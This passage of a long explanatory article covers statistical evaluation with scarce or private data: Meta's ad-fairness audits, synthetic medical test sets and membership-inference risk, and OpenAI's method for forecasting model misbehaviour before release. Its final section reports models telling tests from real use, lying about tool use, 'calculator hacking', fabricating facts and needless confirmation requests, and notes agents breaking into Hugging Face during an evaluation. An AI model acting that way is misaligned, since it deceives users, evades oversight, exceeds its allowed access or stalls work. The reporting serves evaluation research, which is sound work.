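or 2.9 percentage points. Such an ad would exceed the 5% limit about 7% of the time, although its delivery is perfectly fair. With 1,000 impressions, the standard error is 1.6 points and the ad would exceed the limit only about once in 700 times.

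These figures assume independent impressions, but the same person may see an ad several times. If 100 people each see it three times, the standard error rises to 5 points and a fair ad exceeds the 5% limit 27% of the time.

Chance affects the variance more for race than for gender, because Meta adds up the differences for four racial categories. Suppose 56% of eligible impressions go to one category and between 12% and 19% to each of the others, as in Guidehouse's test data. A fair ad with 300 independent impressions would then have an average variance of 3.6%, compared with 2.3% for gender. The coverage targets for race are lower, which allows for more of this chance variance.

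### Where Meta adds noise

Meta adds random noise to the number of impressions in each group before it calculates the variance. Timmaraju and colleagues explain that the VRS requires a count of the people in each group who saw an ad, and that noise helps protect these counts against privacy attacks. Guidehouse quotes Meta as aiming to prevent "adversarial disclosure or re-identification by any party".

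The system needs up-to-date counts while an ad is running. Because privacy losses add up over repeated measurements, Meta divides the impressions into batches, adds fresh noise to each batch and sums the results. Timmaraju and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the totals less precise, since the variance of the noise with N batches is N times as large as with a single measurement.

Meta has not published the batch size or ε, so we can only illustrate the effect on small ads with assumed values, here Laplace noise with ε = 1 and batches of ten impressions. An ad with 300 impressions has 30 batches, and the noise on each group's count has a standard deviation of √30 × 1.41, or 7.7 impressions. If the impressions are split evenly between two groups, the noise adds an error of 1.8 percentage points to each group's share. Together with chance variation, the total error is 3.4 points. For an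 ad with 30,000 impressions, the noise adds only 0.2 points.

Noise usually makes a fair ad look less fair, because the variance formula counts errors in either direction as differences. It therefore tends to worsen Meta's results when ads are well below the limit. It may also cause errors in the VRS, which uses the noisy counts to determine whether an ad has reached too many or too few people in a group. On a small ad, noise or chance can make too many look like too few, or the reverse, and the system may then raise the bid for the wrong people.

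### What the outside reviewer could check

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, it receives a scrambled ad number, the eligible and actual impressions in each group, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage and got exactly Meta's figures. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but does not show that the impression counts were right, because both calculations used the same counts.

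Guidehouse examined the earlier steps by testing Meta's methods on artificial users and ads. It found that noise could raise coverage in two situations. If many ads are just above a limit, noise can push some of them below it, but more of Meta's ads were just below the limits than just above. Noise can also lower the measured variance of ads with few impressions, because Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which Guidehouse considered standard and reasonable. Meta also leaves out some impressions when an ad's daily audience is too small for the noise, but Guidehouse found these omissions too small to affect the result.

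Guidehouse's own standard for sample size was loose for this purpose. Meta estimates the eligible ratios from a sample of about 6,000 users, which gives a margin of error of 1.3 points. When Meta's system returned smaller samples, Guidehouse assessed the effect only if a sample had 385 users or fewer. A sample of 385 has a margin of error of 5 points, as large as the stricter limit.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, object that the noise gives Meta "plausible deniability". If outside researchers or Guidehouse got different results from their own tests, Meta could blame the noise. They also question whether the noise is necessary, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can estimate their race with the same public method, and the reviewer is presumably under strict legal terms. They recommend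 that future settlements require proof that a company has applied differential privacy correctly.

The objection is strongest for a single small ad, where noise could plausibly explain a difference of several points. It is weaker for thousands of ads together, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can calculate how much it should change the overall results. Publishing ε and the batch size would answer much of the objection. Imana and colleagues say that Meta did not give these settings to the public or the reviewer, but Guidehouse says that the agreement on the compliance targets defines them.

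### Testing the system with real ads

Imana and colleagues also tested the VRS from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and insurance. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the VRS on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the VRS brought it below 5%.

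But the ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The settlement does not prevent this, because it counts impressions instead of people. One woman who sees an ad 100 times counts as much as 100 men who each see it once.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS on. This favours the VRS, because those ads tend to be close to their own average. However, Meta's estimates of how many people in each group the ads could reach gave nearly the same ratios. The test ads averaged about 1,500 impressions, so the results are weak evidence about ads with only 300.

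Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced in July that the reviewer had confirmed the company's compliance for the first time. The Justice Department's case summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest covering the period to August 2024. When the department announced the targets, it said court oversight would continue through 27 June 2026, so unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to submit to these reviews. Meta had also voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues declared one of their ads in those categories, its variance for race stayed above 10%.

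### Why Airbnb could gather more data and a small ad cannot

Airbnb estimates one racial gap across all the guests in an experiment, so every new booking request makes that estimate more precise. Under the settlement, each of Meta's ads needs its own estimate. Halving the chance error in the estimate for an ad with 300 impressions would take 1,200 impressions, and the advertiser would have to pay for the additional 900. Many small ads finish running before anyone could measure their delivery precisely.

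The coverage targets give small ads a lot of weight because every ad above the minimum number of impressions counts equally. Imana and colleagues report that, of about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms with at least 300 impressions each, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, the coverage figure depends mostly on the ads that Meta can measure least precisely, which account for only a small share of impressions.

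Combining results from small ads would help, but averaging their deviations could hide skew, since an ad that favours men would cancel out one that favours women. A reviewer could instead average the squared deviations and subtract the amount expected from chance and noise. To calculate that amount, the reviewer would need to know how often people saw the same ad and how much noise Meta had added. The remainder would estimate how skewed the ads are overall, but not which ones are skewed.

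## Medical test sets: replacing scarce patients with synthetic ones

A hospital may have no more patients of a certain kind to recruit, so some researchers propose generating synthetic ones. *Can you rely on your model evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach, using a generator to enlarge small subgroups of a test set. Synthetic test data might solve both the reliability and privacy problems of a small evaluation set, because the supply is unlimited and no record describes a real person.

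### How a generator makes patients to order

A generator is a model that learns what real records look like and then produces new ones. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, made one for chest CT images by retraining Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model that turns text into pictures:

1. They added random noise to real images and trained the generator to remove it. Each image came with a line of text giving the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, so the generator learned which features go with which description.
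2. For one image in ten, they left the text blank. This taught the generator what chest images look like in general, so that it could later emphasise whatever is specific to a description.
3. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in 100 steps, guided by a description such as an 85-year-old woman with COVID-19.
4. The evaluator runs the diagnostic model on thousands of these images and compares its answers with the diagnoses in the descriptions.

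No doctor has to label the images, because the evaluator chose each diagnosis in advance. But if the generator produces healthy lungs when the prompt specifies COVID-19, a diagnostic model that correctly classifies them as healthy is marked wrong.

### How many real patients a synthetic set can replace

Suppose a diagnostic model has accuracy p for the real patients in a subgroup and p + b on an unlimited number of synthetic ones. The difference b is the generator's bias. An estimate from n real patients has no bias, but chance gives it an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. An estimate from m synthetic patients has an average squared error of

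b² + (p + b)(1 − p − b)/m.

Generating more records shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. Even an unlimited synthetic set is therefore more accurate than n real patients only while

p(1 − p)/n > b².

At 90% accuracy and a bias of 5 points, this means fewer than 0.09/0.0025 = 36 real patients.

| Generator's bias | Real patients a synthetic set can replace, at 90% accuracy |
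|---|---|
| 1 point | 900 |
| 2 points | 225 |
| 5 points | 36 |
| 10 points | 9 |

If synthetic records biased estimates by 5 points, they would still give the hypothetical hospital a better estimate than real records for its 20 minority patients, but a worse one for its whole cohort of 200.

The synthetic estimate would also look far more certain than it is. If the model scored 85% on 20,000 synthetic patients, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval from 84.5% to 85.5%, which excludes the true 90%. The interval from 20 real patients is about 30 points wide, but it usually contains the true value. The review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that analysts who treat synthetic records like observed ones can get biased results and invalid inferences.

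For rare failures, the generator's relative error matters. If the synthetic failure rate is off by a fraction c of the true rate, the synthetic set is about as useful as a real set expected to contain 1/c² failures. That is 25 failures if the rate is off by a fifth, but only one if the generator doubles it.

### What a generator can borrow and what it cannot know

A generator can describe a small group better than the group's own few records do because it also learns from everyone else. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write the quantity of interest for group r as

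θ_r = θ₀ + δ_r,

where θ₀ is what all groups share and δ_r is how this group departs from it. Ribs, lungs and the usual traces of COVID-19 look similar in most people, so a generator can learn them from the majority. It can learn the departure only from the group itself or from related data that contain it. The less it has seen of the group, the more its output will resemble everyone else.

Bi and colleagues point out that borrowing too much biases the result for the group. In a test set, this bias can hide the problem the evaluator is looking for. If a model fails on minority patients because their scans differ in some way, and the generator has missed that difference, the model will seem to work equally well for them.

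The hospital has only one patient with the rare disease, which leaves almost no data to learn from. *SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) offers a tool for such cases that uses no real records. The user takes a set of medical rules for a common disease, such as bronchitis, and shifts its symptoms and test results by a chosen amount to invent a rare variant. This endangers nobody's privacy, and it can show how different a disease must be before an algorithm notices it. But the researchers say the data are not meant to help anyone understand the real disease, so testing a model on the data cannot show how well it diagnoses that disease.

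### A synthetic test set of chest images

Ibrahim and colleagues compared synthetic and real test sets using 168,694 CT images from 1,718 patients, all either normal or showing COVID-19. They trained five versions of a diagnostic model on real images and tested them on three sets.

| Test set | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Large real set, which served as the truth | 71,037 | 746 |
| Small real set, like one a hospital might have | 16,761 | 187 |
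| Synthetic set with the large set's mix of patients | 71,037 | none |

The researchers repeated the synthetic test with five separately generated sets. They divided the patients by sex and five age bands into ten subgroups. In some subgroups, such as women over 80, the small real set had fewer than 200 images, or about two patients' worth at an average of 90 images each.

The researchers first checked whether each test set ranked the subgroups correctly, from the model's best to its worst. They could rank seven of the ten. The table gives each test set's rank correlation with the large real set, with 95% intervals in brackets. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if it is unrelated. Recall is the share of COVID-19 images that the model recognises. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four cells of the confusion matrix into one score, which is 1 for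 a perfect model and 0 for guessing. AUC-PR summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged images that really show COVID-19.

| Measure | Synthetic set | Small real set |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.00) | 0.61 (0.29 to 0.68) |
| Recall | 1.00 (0.86 to 1.00) | 0.68 (0.29 to 0.82) |
| AUC-PR | 0.43 (0.14 to 0.75) | weak (0.11 to 0.85) |

The synthetic set ranked the subgroups perfectly on two measures and poorly on the third. The researchers conclude that neither set can rank these subgroups by AUC-PR. A hospital without a large real set would not know which measures to trust.

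The synthetic set was less reliable for estimating the size of the scores. Its advantage depended on how many images of a subgroup the small real set contained.

| Images in the small real set | Average MCC error, small real set | Average MCC error, synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

At 90 images per patient, 1,500 images come from only about 17 people. Oddly, the synthetic set did worse in the larger subgroups, which the generator should model best. With so few subgroups, one or two may have largely determined the averages. Ibrahim and colleagues say that evaluators should recalibrate the threshold for each generator and each measure.

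Across all subgroups combined, the model's accuracy was 99.6% on the small real set and 98.7% on a synthetic set of the same size. The bias is less than one percentage point, but it roughly triples the measured error rate, from 0.4% to 1.3%. Such a synthetic set can replace only about 48 independent real images.

The test also favoured the generator. The researchers trained it on images of 644 patients, then pooled those patients with 289 others to form the two real test sets, so about 70% of the patients in the large set were also in the generator's training data. A hospital with few patients has no such collection to train on.

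It is also unclear how well the synthetic images represent the age groups. A separate model correctly classified the intended sex in about 85% of them but the intended age band in only 33% to 37%, compared with 20% for random guessing. That model may be poor at judging age. But if the images don't show how old age changes the lungs, they can't be used to test whether those changes make a diagnostic model less accurate.

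### Intensive-care records in 32 subgroups

The same team had already tried the approach on vital signs in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025), using two public databases, eICU (113,380 intensive-care patients) and MIMIC-III (38,129). Their models used the first 24 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care or stay longer than three days.

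The researchers split the records into 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each subgroup, they treated 80% of the real records as the ground truth and the other 20% as the small test set, then generated a synthetic set the same size as the ground truth. The table shows the average error in the AUC for their best generator.

| Data and prediction | Small real set | Synthetic set | Subgroups where the synthetic set was closer |
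|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

The synthetic sets reduced the average error by 33% to 43%, but the small real set was at least as good in roughly a quarter of the subgroups. Synthetic sets from two older generators were better than the real set in only 44% to 72% of subgroups.

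A generator that is good for training models can be worse for testing them. With one of the older generators, a model trained on synthetic eICU records predicted deaths almost as well as one trained on real records, with an AUC 0.003 lower. But when the researchers trained a model on real records and tested it on synthetic ones, the AUC was off by 0.019. They explain that generators smooth out rare patterns, and that a model can adapt to the smoother data during training but not afterward. Their best generator reduces the problem with penalties that pull the synthetic records closer to the real ones.

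They tuned the strength of these penalties separately for each database and prediction, which takes plenty of real data. As in the CT study, the records used as the truth came from the generator's training data. The results therefore show how well a generator can reproduce a large collection it was trained on, but they are weaker evidence of what it could do for a hospital that has only the small set.

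### What a few real cases can prove

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, worked out when an evaluator can draw firm conclusions from many synthetic cases and a few real ones. Their method divides all possible cases into regions, each centred on one real test case. With unlimited data, the model's true error rate is at least

F − Σ (over all regions i) p_i · d_i.

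F is the error rate on synthetic cases, p_i is the share of the real population in region i, and d_i measures how much the model's errors on real and synthetic cases differ in that region. A generator that produces realistic cases makes d_i small and the bound tight. In practice, this requires a generator already trained on related data, some target data to adapt it, and preferably several hundred labelled real cases.

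With limited data, the method also subtracts an allowance for chance. At about 80% confidence and with K real cases, this allowance is at least √(ln 5/(2K)), or 4 percentage points for 500 cases. For the hospital's 20 minority patients it is 20 points, so the bound would be uninformative for a model that errs on 10% of patients.

The result also gives only a lower limit on the error rate. It can show that a model is worse than some standard, but a hospital usually needs to know that a model is good enough. Hoang Thanh and colleagues leave a matching upper limit to future work.

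One of their experiments shows that a poor generator can inflate the estimated error rate. They predicted which customers of a Portuguese bank would open a savings deposit, and their models had a true error rate of about 10%. Customers who opened one made up 12% of the full data but 40% of a test set of 500. With generators trained on that small, skewed set, the estimated error rate was 35% to 48%, compared with 11% to 20% for generators trained on larger and more representative data. The lower limit, which uses selected synthetic cases, stayed between 7% and 9% even with the poor generators.

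### Why synthetic records misled the recidivism auditors

Zaccour and colleagues also gave synthetic records to the simulated auditors of their recidivism and insurance models. They trained four generators on 7,500 recidivism records or 20,000 insurance records, then had each generator produce 100 sets of the same size.

All four generators understated the racial gaps. Three still showed a larger gap when the true gap was larger. Records from the fourth, PrivBayes, which is designed to satisfy differential privacy, suggested equal treatment regardless of the true gap. The researchers report detailed results for PrivBayes and two of the others. Among these three, fewer than 1% of estimates of a large gap fell inside the full evaluation set's confidence interval, compared with 18% of estimates from a random 3% of the real recidivism records, about 230 people. The researchers conclude that synthetic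 data should not replace real data in fairness evaluations.

The medical studies reached the opposite conclusion partly because they compared synthetic records with small groups of real patients, an easier test than the auditors' comparison with thousands of real people. In 7,750 recidivism records, chance moves the measured gap by only about 1 point, so a generator that biases the gap by more than that gives a worse estimate than the real records.

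The generators also worked differently. The medical ones produced patients for each subgroup on request, and the one for CT images started from a model already trained on a vast collection of pictures. The auditors' generators started from scratch and treated race as one more column in a table. A racial gap depends on how race relates to the other columns, so a generator can reproduce each column accurately on its own and still lose the gap by failing to preserve those relationships.

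The prediction task also matters, because a generator is more likely to fail to reproduce weak statistical relationships. COVID-19 leaves visible traces in the lungs, and the diagnostic model was almost always right. The recidivism model was right only 68% of the time, as reoffending is hard to predict from the available records.

Neither medical study enforced privacy. PrivBayes, which does, hid the gaps completely, but Zaccour and colleagues did not test it without noise, so their results don't show how much of the failure the privacy protection caused.

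### Whether synthetic records protect anyone

A synthetic record does not describe a real person, but a generator can copy parts of the records it was trained on. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that they did not test for this. The risk may be greatest in the subgroups where synthetic data are most useful. If a generator was trained on images of only two women over 80 with COVID-19, the images it produces of such women may resemble those of the two patients.

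*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) measured the danger for written records. The researchers repeatedly assembled a private collection with or without a target record and generated synthetic texts from it. A simulated attacker who had the target record then judged whether it had been in the collection by scoring its similarity to the synthetic texts, using measures such as shared phrases.

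The researchers compared outlying records, records with rare labels and random ones. The table gives the attack's AUC for a small language model trained on the private texts, first without privacy noise and then at ε = 4. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. These attackers had no access to the generator.

| Private texts | Outlying records | Rare labels | Random records |
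|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about drug side effects | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.84 → 0.59 | 0.81 → 0.53 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.55 |
| EU legal documents | 0.83 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.67 → 0.55 |

Synthetic texts produced without noise can come close to revealing a list of members. In three of the four collections studied, the best attack found 34% to 61% of the outlying members while wrongly flagging at most 5% of non-members. In the discharge summaries, patients with at least eight additional illnesses were the most exposed. An attacker who could also query the generator reached an AUC of 0.77 for these patients.

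An AUC may not show how exposed unusual records are. Sun and colleagues tested an attack on outlying and random legal documents, using the same non-members for both. The attack identified 50% of the outlying members but only 12% of the random ones, again with at most 5% false alarms.

Differential privacy removed most of the leakage. The researchers report that the average AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.59. They argue that the protection is uneven, because outlying records stayed easier to attack than random ones and a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage.

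Both the remaining leakage and its concentration could be largely due to chance. The researchers tried 32 similarity measures and reported the one that turned out best. With about 50 collections of each kind, a useless measure's AUC has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.06, so the best of 32 could easily reach 0.55 to 0.6 by chance. And if every record's score were random noise, normally distributed around zero, the top tenth of records would still hold 44% of the positive total. A direct comparison at ε = 4 on the posts about side effects gives better evidence that protection is uneven. The AUC was 0.13 higher for outlying records than for random ones, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.24. Even there, the attack could confidently identify only 7% of the outlying members.

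Differential privacy can make synthetic records reasonably safe, but it also limits what they can show about very small groups. At ε = 1, a generator can learn almost nothing specific about a disease that only one patient has.

### Checking and correcting a synthetic estimate

If a test set is small enough to benefit from synthetic data, comparing the model's results on real and synthetic patients won't reliably reveal the generator's bias. At 90% accuracy, a synthetic set with a bias of 5 points estimates the model's accuracy about as well as 36 real patients would, but detecting that bias with 80% power takes about 280 real patients. With its 20 minority patients, the hospital could reliably detect only a bias of about 19 points or more.

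The evaluator can instead learn about the bias from earlier tasks where real data are plentiful. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) develops methods that do this by comparing real and synthetic results on those tasks. In the simplest version of this idea, the evaluator records the generator's error on 19 earlier tasks. If the new task is as likely as any of the others to have the largest error, there is a 95% chance that its error is no larger than the worst of the 19. That assumption is doubtful if the earlier tasks involved large groups and the new one involves a group that barely appears in the generator's training data.

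If the evaluator knows roughly how large the bias is, combining the two estimates is better than choosing between them. The best weight for the real estimate is b²/(b² + v), where b is the bias of the synthetic estimate and v is the squared standard error of the real one. With 20 real patients and a bias of 5 points, the real estimate gets a weight of 36% and the synthetic one 64%. The typical error is then 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the real patients alone and 5 for the synthetic ones alone. A test on 56 real patients would be equally accurate, so adding the synthetic set is equivalent to testing 36 more real patients.

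Other methods need no guess about the bias. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data to increase statistical power when the synthetic data are good and falls back on the real data when they are poor. The error rate stays below a limit the user sets, however bad the synthetic data are.

In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that synthetic data help most when their errors and those of the real data predict each other. A simple correction shows why. The evaluator generates a synthetic counterpart for each real patient, measures the average difference in the model's results between the two, and uses it to adjust the result from a large synthetic set, which cancels out the generator's bias. If the results for patients and their counterparts have a correlation of r, the best version of this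 correction multiplies the variance of the estimate from real patients alone by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, 20 patients would give an estimate as precise as about 105 would without synthetic data, but with a correlation of 0.5 the equivalent would be only 27.

Every such correction makes the published figure depend on real patients again, so the figure needs privacy protection. Suppose the hospital's synthetic set comes entirely from other people's records, and it publishes the weighted estimate at ε = 1. Because the real patients count for only 36% of the result, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points instead of 7.1. The total error is 4.7 points, compared with 9.7 for a noisy estimate from the 20 patients alone. But if the generator's bias is really 15 points, the same weights give an error of 10.3 points, and the hospital cannot tell from 20 patients which of the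 two biases its generator has.

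## OpenAI: estimating rare failures from private conversations

Unlike hospitals, which consider synthetic patients because they have too few real ones, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has more real conversations than anyone could read. But many of the failures it worries about are so rare that even a large sample contains only a handful. The conversations are also private, so outsiders who want to check its models cannot get access to them.

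In June 2026, OpenAI presented Deployment Simulation, a method that uses past conversations to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with a released model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes names and other identifying details.
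2. It discards the old model's reply and lets the unreleased model write a new one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another language model, the grader, labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

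The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful replies, such as helping with violent crime or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine mostly involve deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

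All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. They also excluded all data from employees, Enterprise customers, outside software that calls the models directly, and the coding tool Codex. The forecasts therefore describe only part of the models' use.

OpenAI also tests new models on difficult prompts, selected from real conversations because earlier models answered them badly. These show how a model copes with hard cases, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Tests written from scratch have a different weakness, because models recognise them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified at least 98.9% of the material from each conventional test as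 a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would therefore be unlikely to behave well in the simulation.

### How good the forecasts were

Before a launch, a developer wants to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The difficult prompts cover nine kinds, and the researchers compared both methods over three launches, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

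In five of the 13 cases, only the simulation was right. There was no case in which only the difficult prompts were right. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the difficult prompts, so that test could not show whether failures had become more or less common. Excluding those three, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The researchers made the predictions for two of the three launches retrospectively.

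Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies typically meant a real rate of about 7 or 15. A developer could instead assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The table compares the two forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. It shows the three kinds of misbehaviour where the simulation improved most on the no-change forecast, followed by the three where it did worst.

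| Misbehaviour | No-change forecast (GPT-5.2's real rate) | Simulation | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The researchers scored each forecast p against the real share of failures q with

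L = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

which is higher the more surprising the real outcome would be if the forecast were right. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, so it offers no evidence that the simulation is better overall.

Common failures have the most influence on this average. Without fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the simulation would have done better overall, and without lying about tools it would have done much worse. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers most need to foresee large changes, but selecting cases by how much the rate changed puts a no-change forecast at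 a disadvantage, and nobody can select them that way before the release.

The team had registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It registered new ones on 20 April after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. The researchers later found two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation. After they corrected these, the simulation's forecasts still beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour. The p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers no longer treat the result as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

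### Why more conversations would not have fixed the worst forecast

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Chance cannot explain a miss of that size. The forecast corresponds to roughly three cases in about 200,000 replayed conversations, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. If GPT-5.4 had misbehaved as often in the simulation as in real use, the researchers would have seen about 70 cases. Replaying ten times as many conversations would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong rate.

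To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let r(A→B) be the failure rate when model A answers conversations that users had with model B, and r(A) the rate in A's real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right measures how much the users' side of the conversations changed between the two models. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so any difference must come from the simulation or from chance. The two factors can partly cancel each other out.

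Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the live service perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this.

Changes in how people use the model are harder to correct for. The researchers found that failure rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all of the variation. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations, even though that means a smaller sample.

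OpenAI has since changed how it reports the forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in July, compares a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so that distortions common to both cancel out. The company found four significant changes, including a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. If it tested about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, as in the study, chance alone could account for up to two of the four.

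The simulation had also become more faithful. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release, because the simulation had changed too much since.

### What a clean run can rule out

Suppose the new model writes 100,000 replies and the grader finds no case of some dangerous failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/100,000, or 0.003%. At that rate, a billion replies could still include up to 30,000 failures. If the grader found no failures in 1.3 million replies, as many as there were conversations in the whole study, the limit would still allow up to about 2,300 failures per billion.

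OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average and none 37% of the time. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance would require simulating 30 million. Developers can improve these odds by choosing conversations where failures are more likely, as OpenAI does with a sampling method called LASER.

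Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than counting a known one, because somebody has to notice the pattern. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 real conversations, they could then rule out new kinds that occur in more than 0.003% of replies, the same limit that 100,000 failure-free replies give for a failure the grader already checks for.

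Little evidence supports the assumption about the audit. In retrospect, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But calculator hacking was common, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in that period.

Old conversations may also contain nothing that would provoke a new failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes unusually hard test problems as central to the incident. Replaying ordinary chats would probably not put a model in that situation.

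### When false alarms outnumber failures

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Suppose a model fails in 2 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. In a million replies, the grader flags 20 real failures and 100 good replies. The measured rate is 12 per 100,000, six times the true rate.

Now suppose the next model fails twice as often. The grader flags 40 real failures and mistakenly flags 100 good replies again, so the total rises from 120 to 140. The measured failure rate rises by only 17%, even though the true rate has doubled. The difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of about 16, so a rise of 20 could easily be chance.

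Checking the forecast after release would not expose the problem, because the same grader labels both sets of conversations. If the simulation contained 20 real failures per million replies and actual use contained 40, the flagged totals would again be 120 and 140. The forecast would seem to be off by a factor of 1.17, better than the study's median, even though it was off by a factor of 2 for real failures.

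The published rates limit how common false alarms can be, since a grader cannot wrongly flag more replies than it flags in total. OpenAI's graders flagged 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies for extremism, so false alarms for extremism must have been very rare. They flagged 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for fabricated facts, so false alarms there could be much more common. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour and that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others.

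Privacy protection may be adding to those mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but the company suspects that removing identifying details caused false alarms and affected the two models differently. The card does not explain how. Perhaps a model answers as if it knew a name that had been removed, and the grader counts this as a fabrication.

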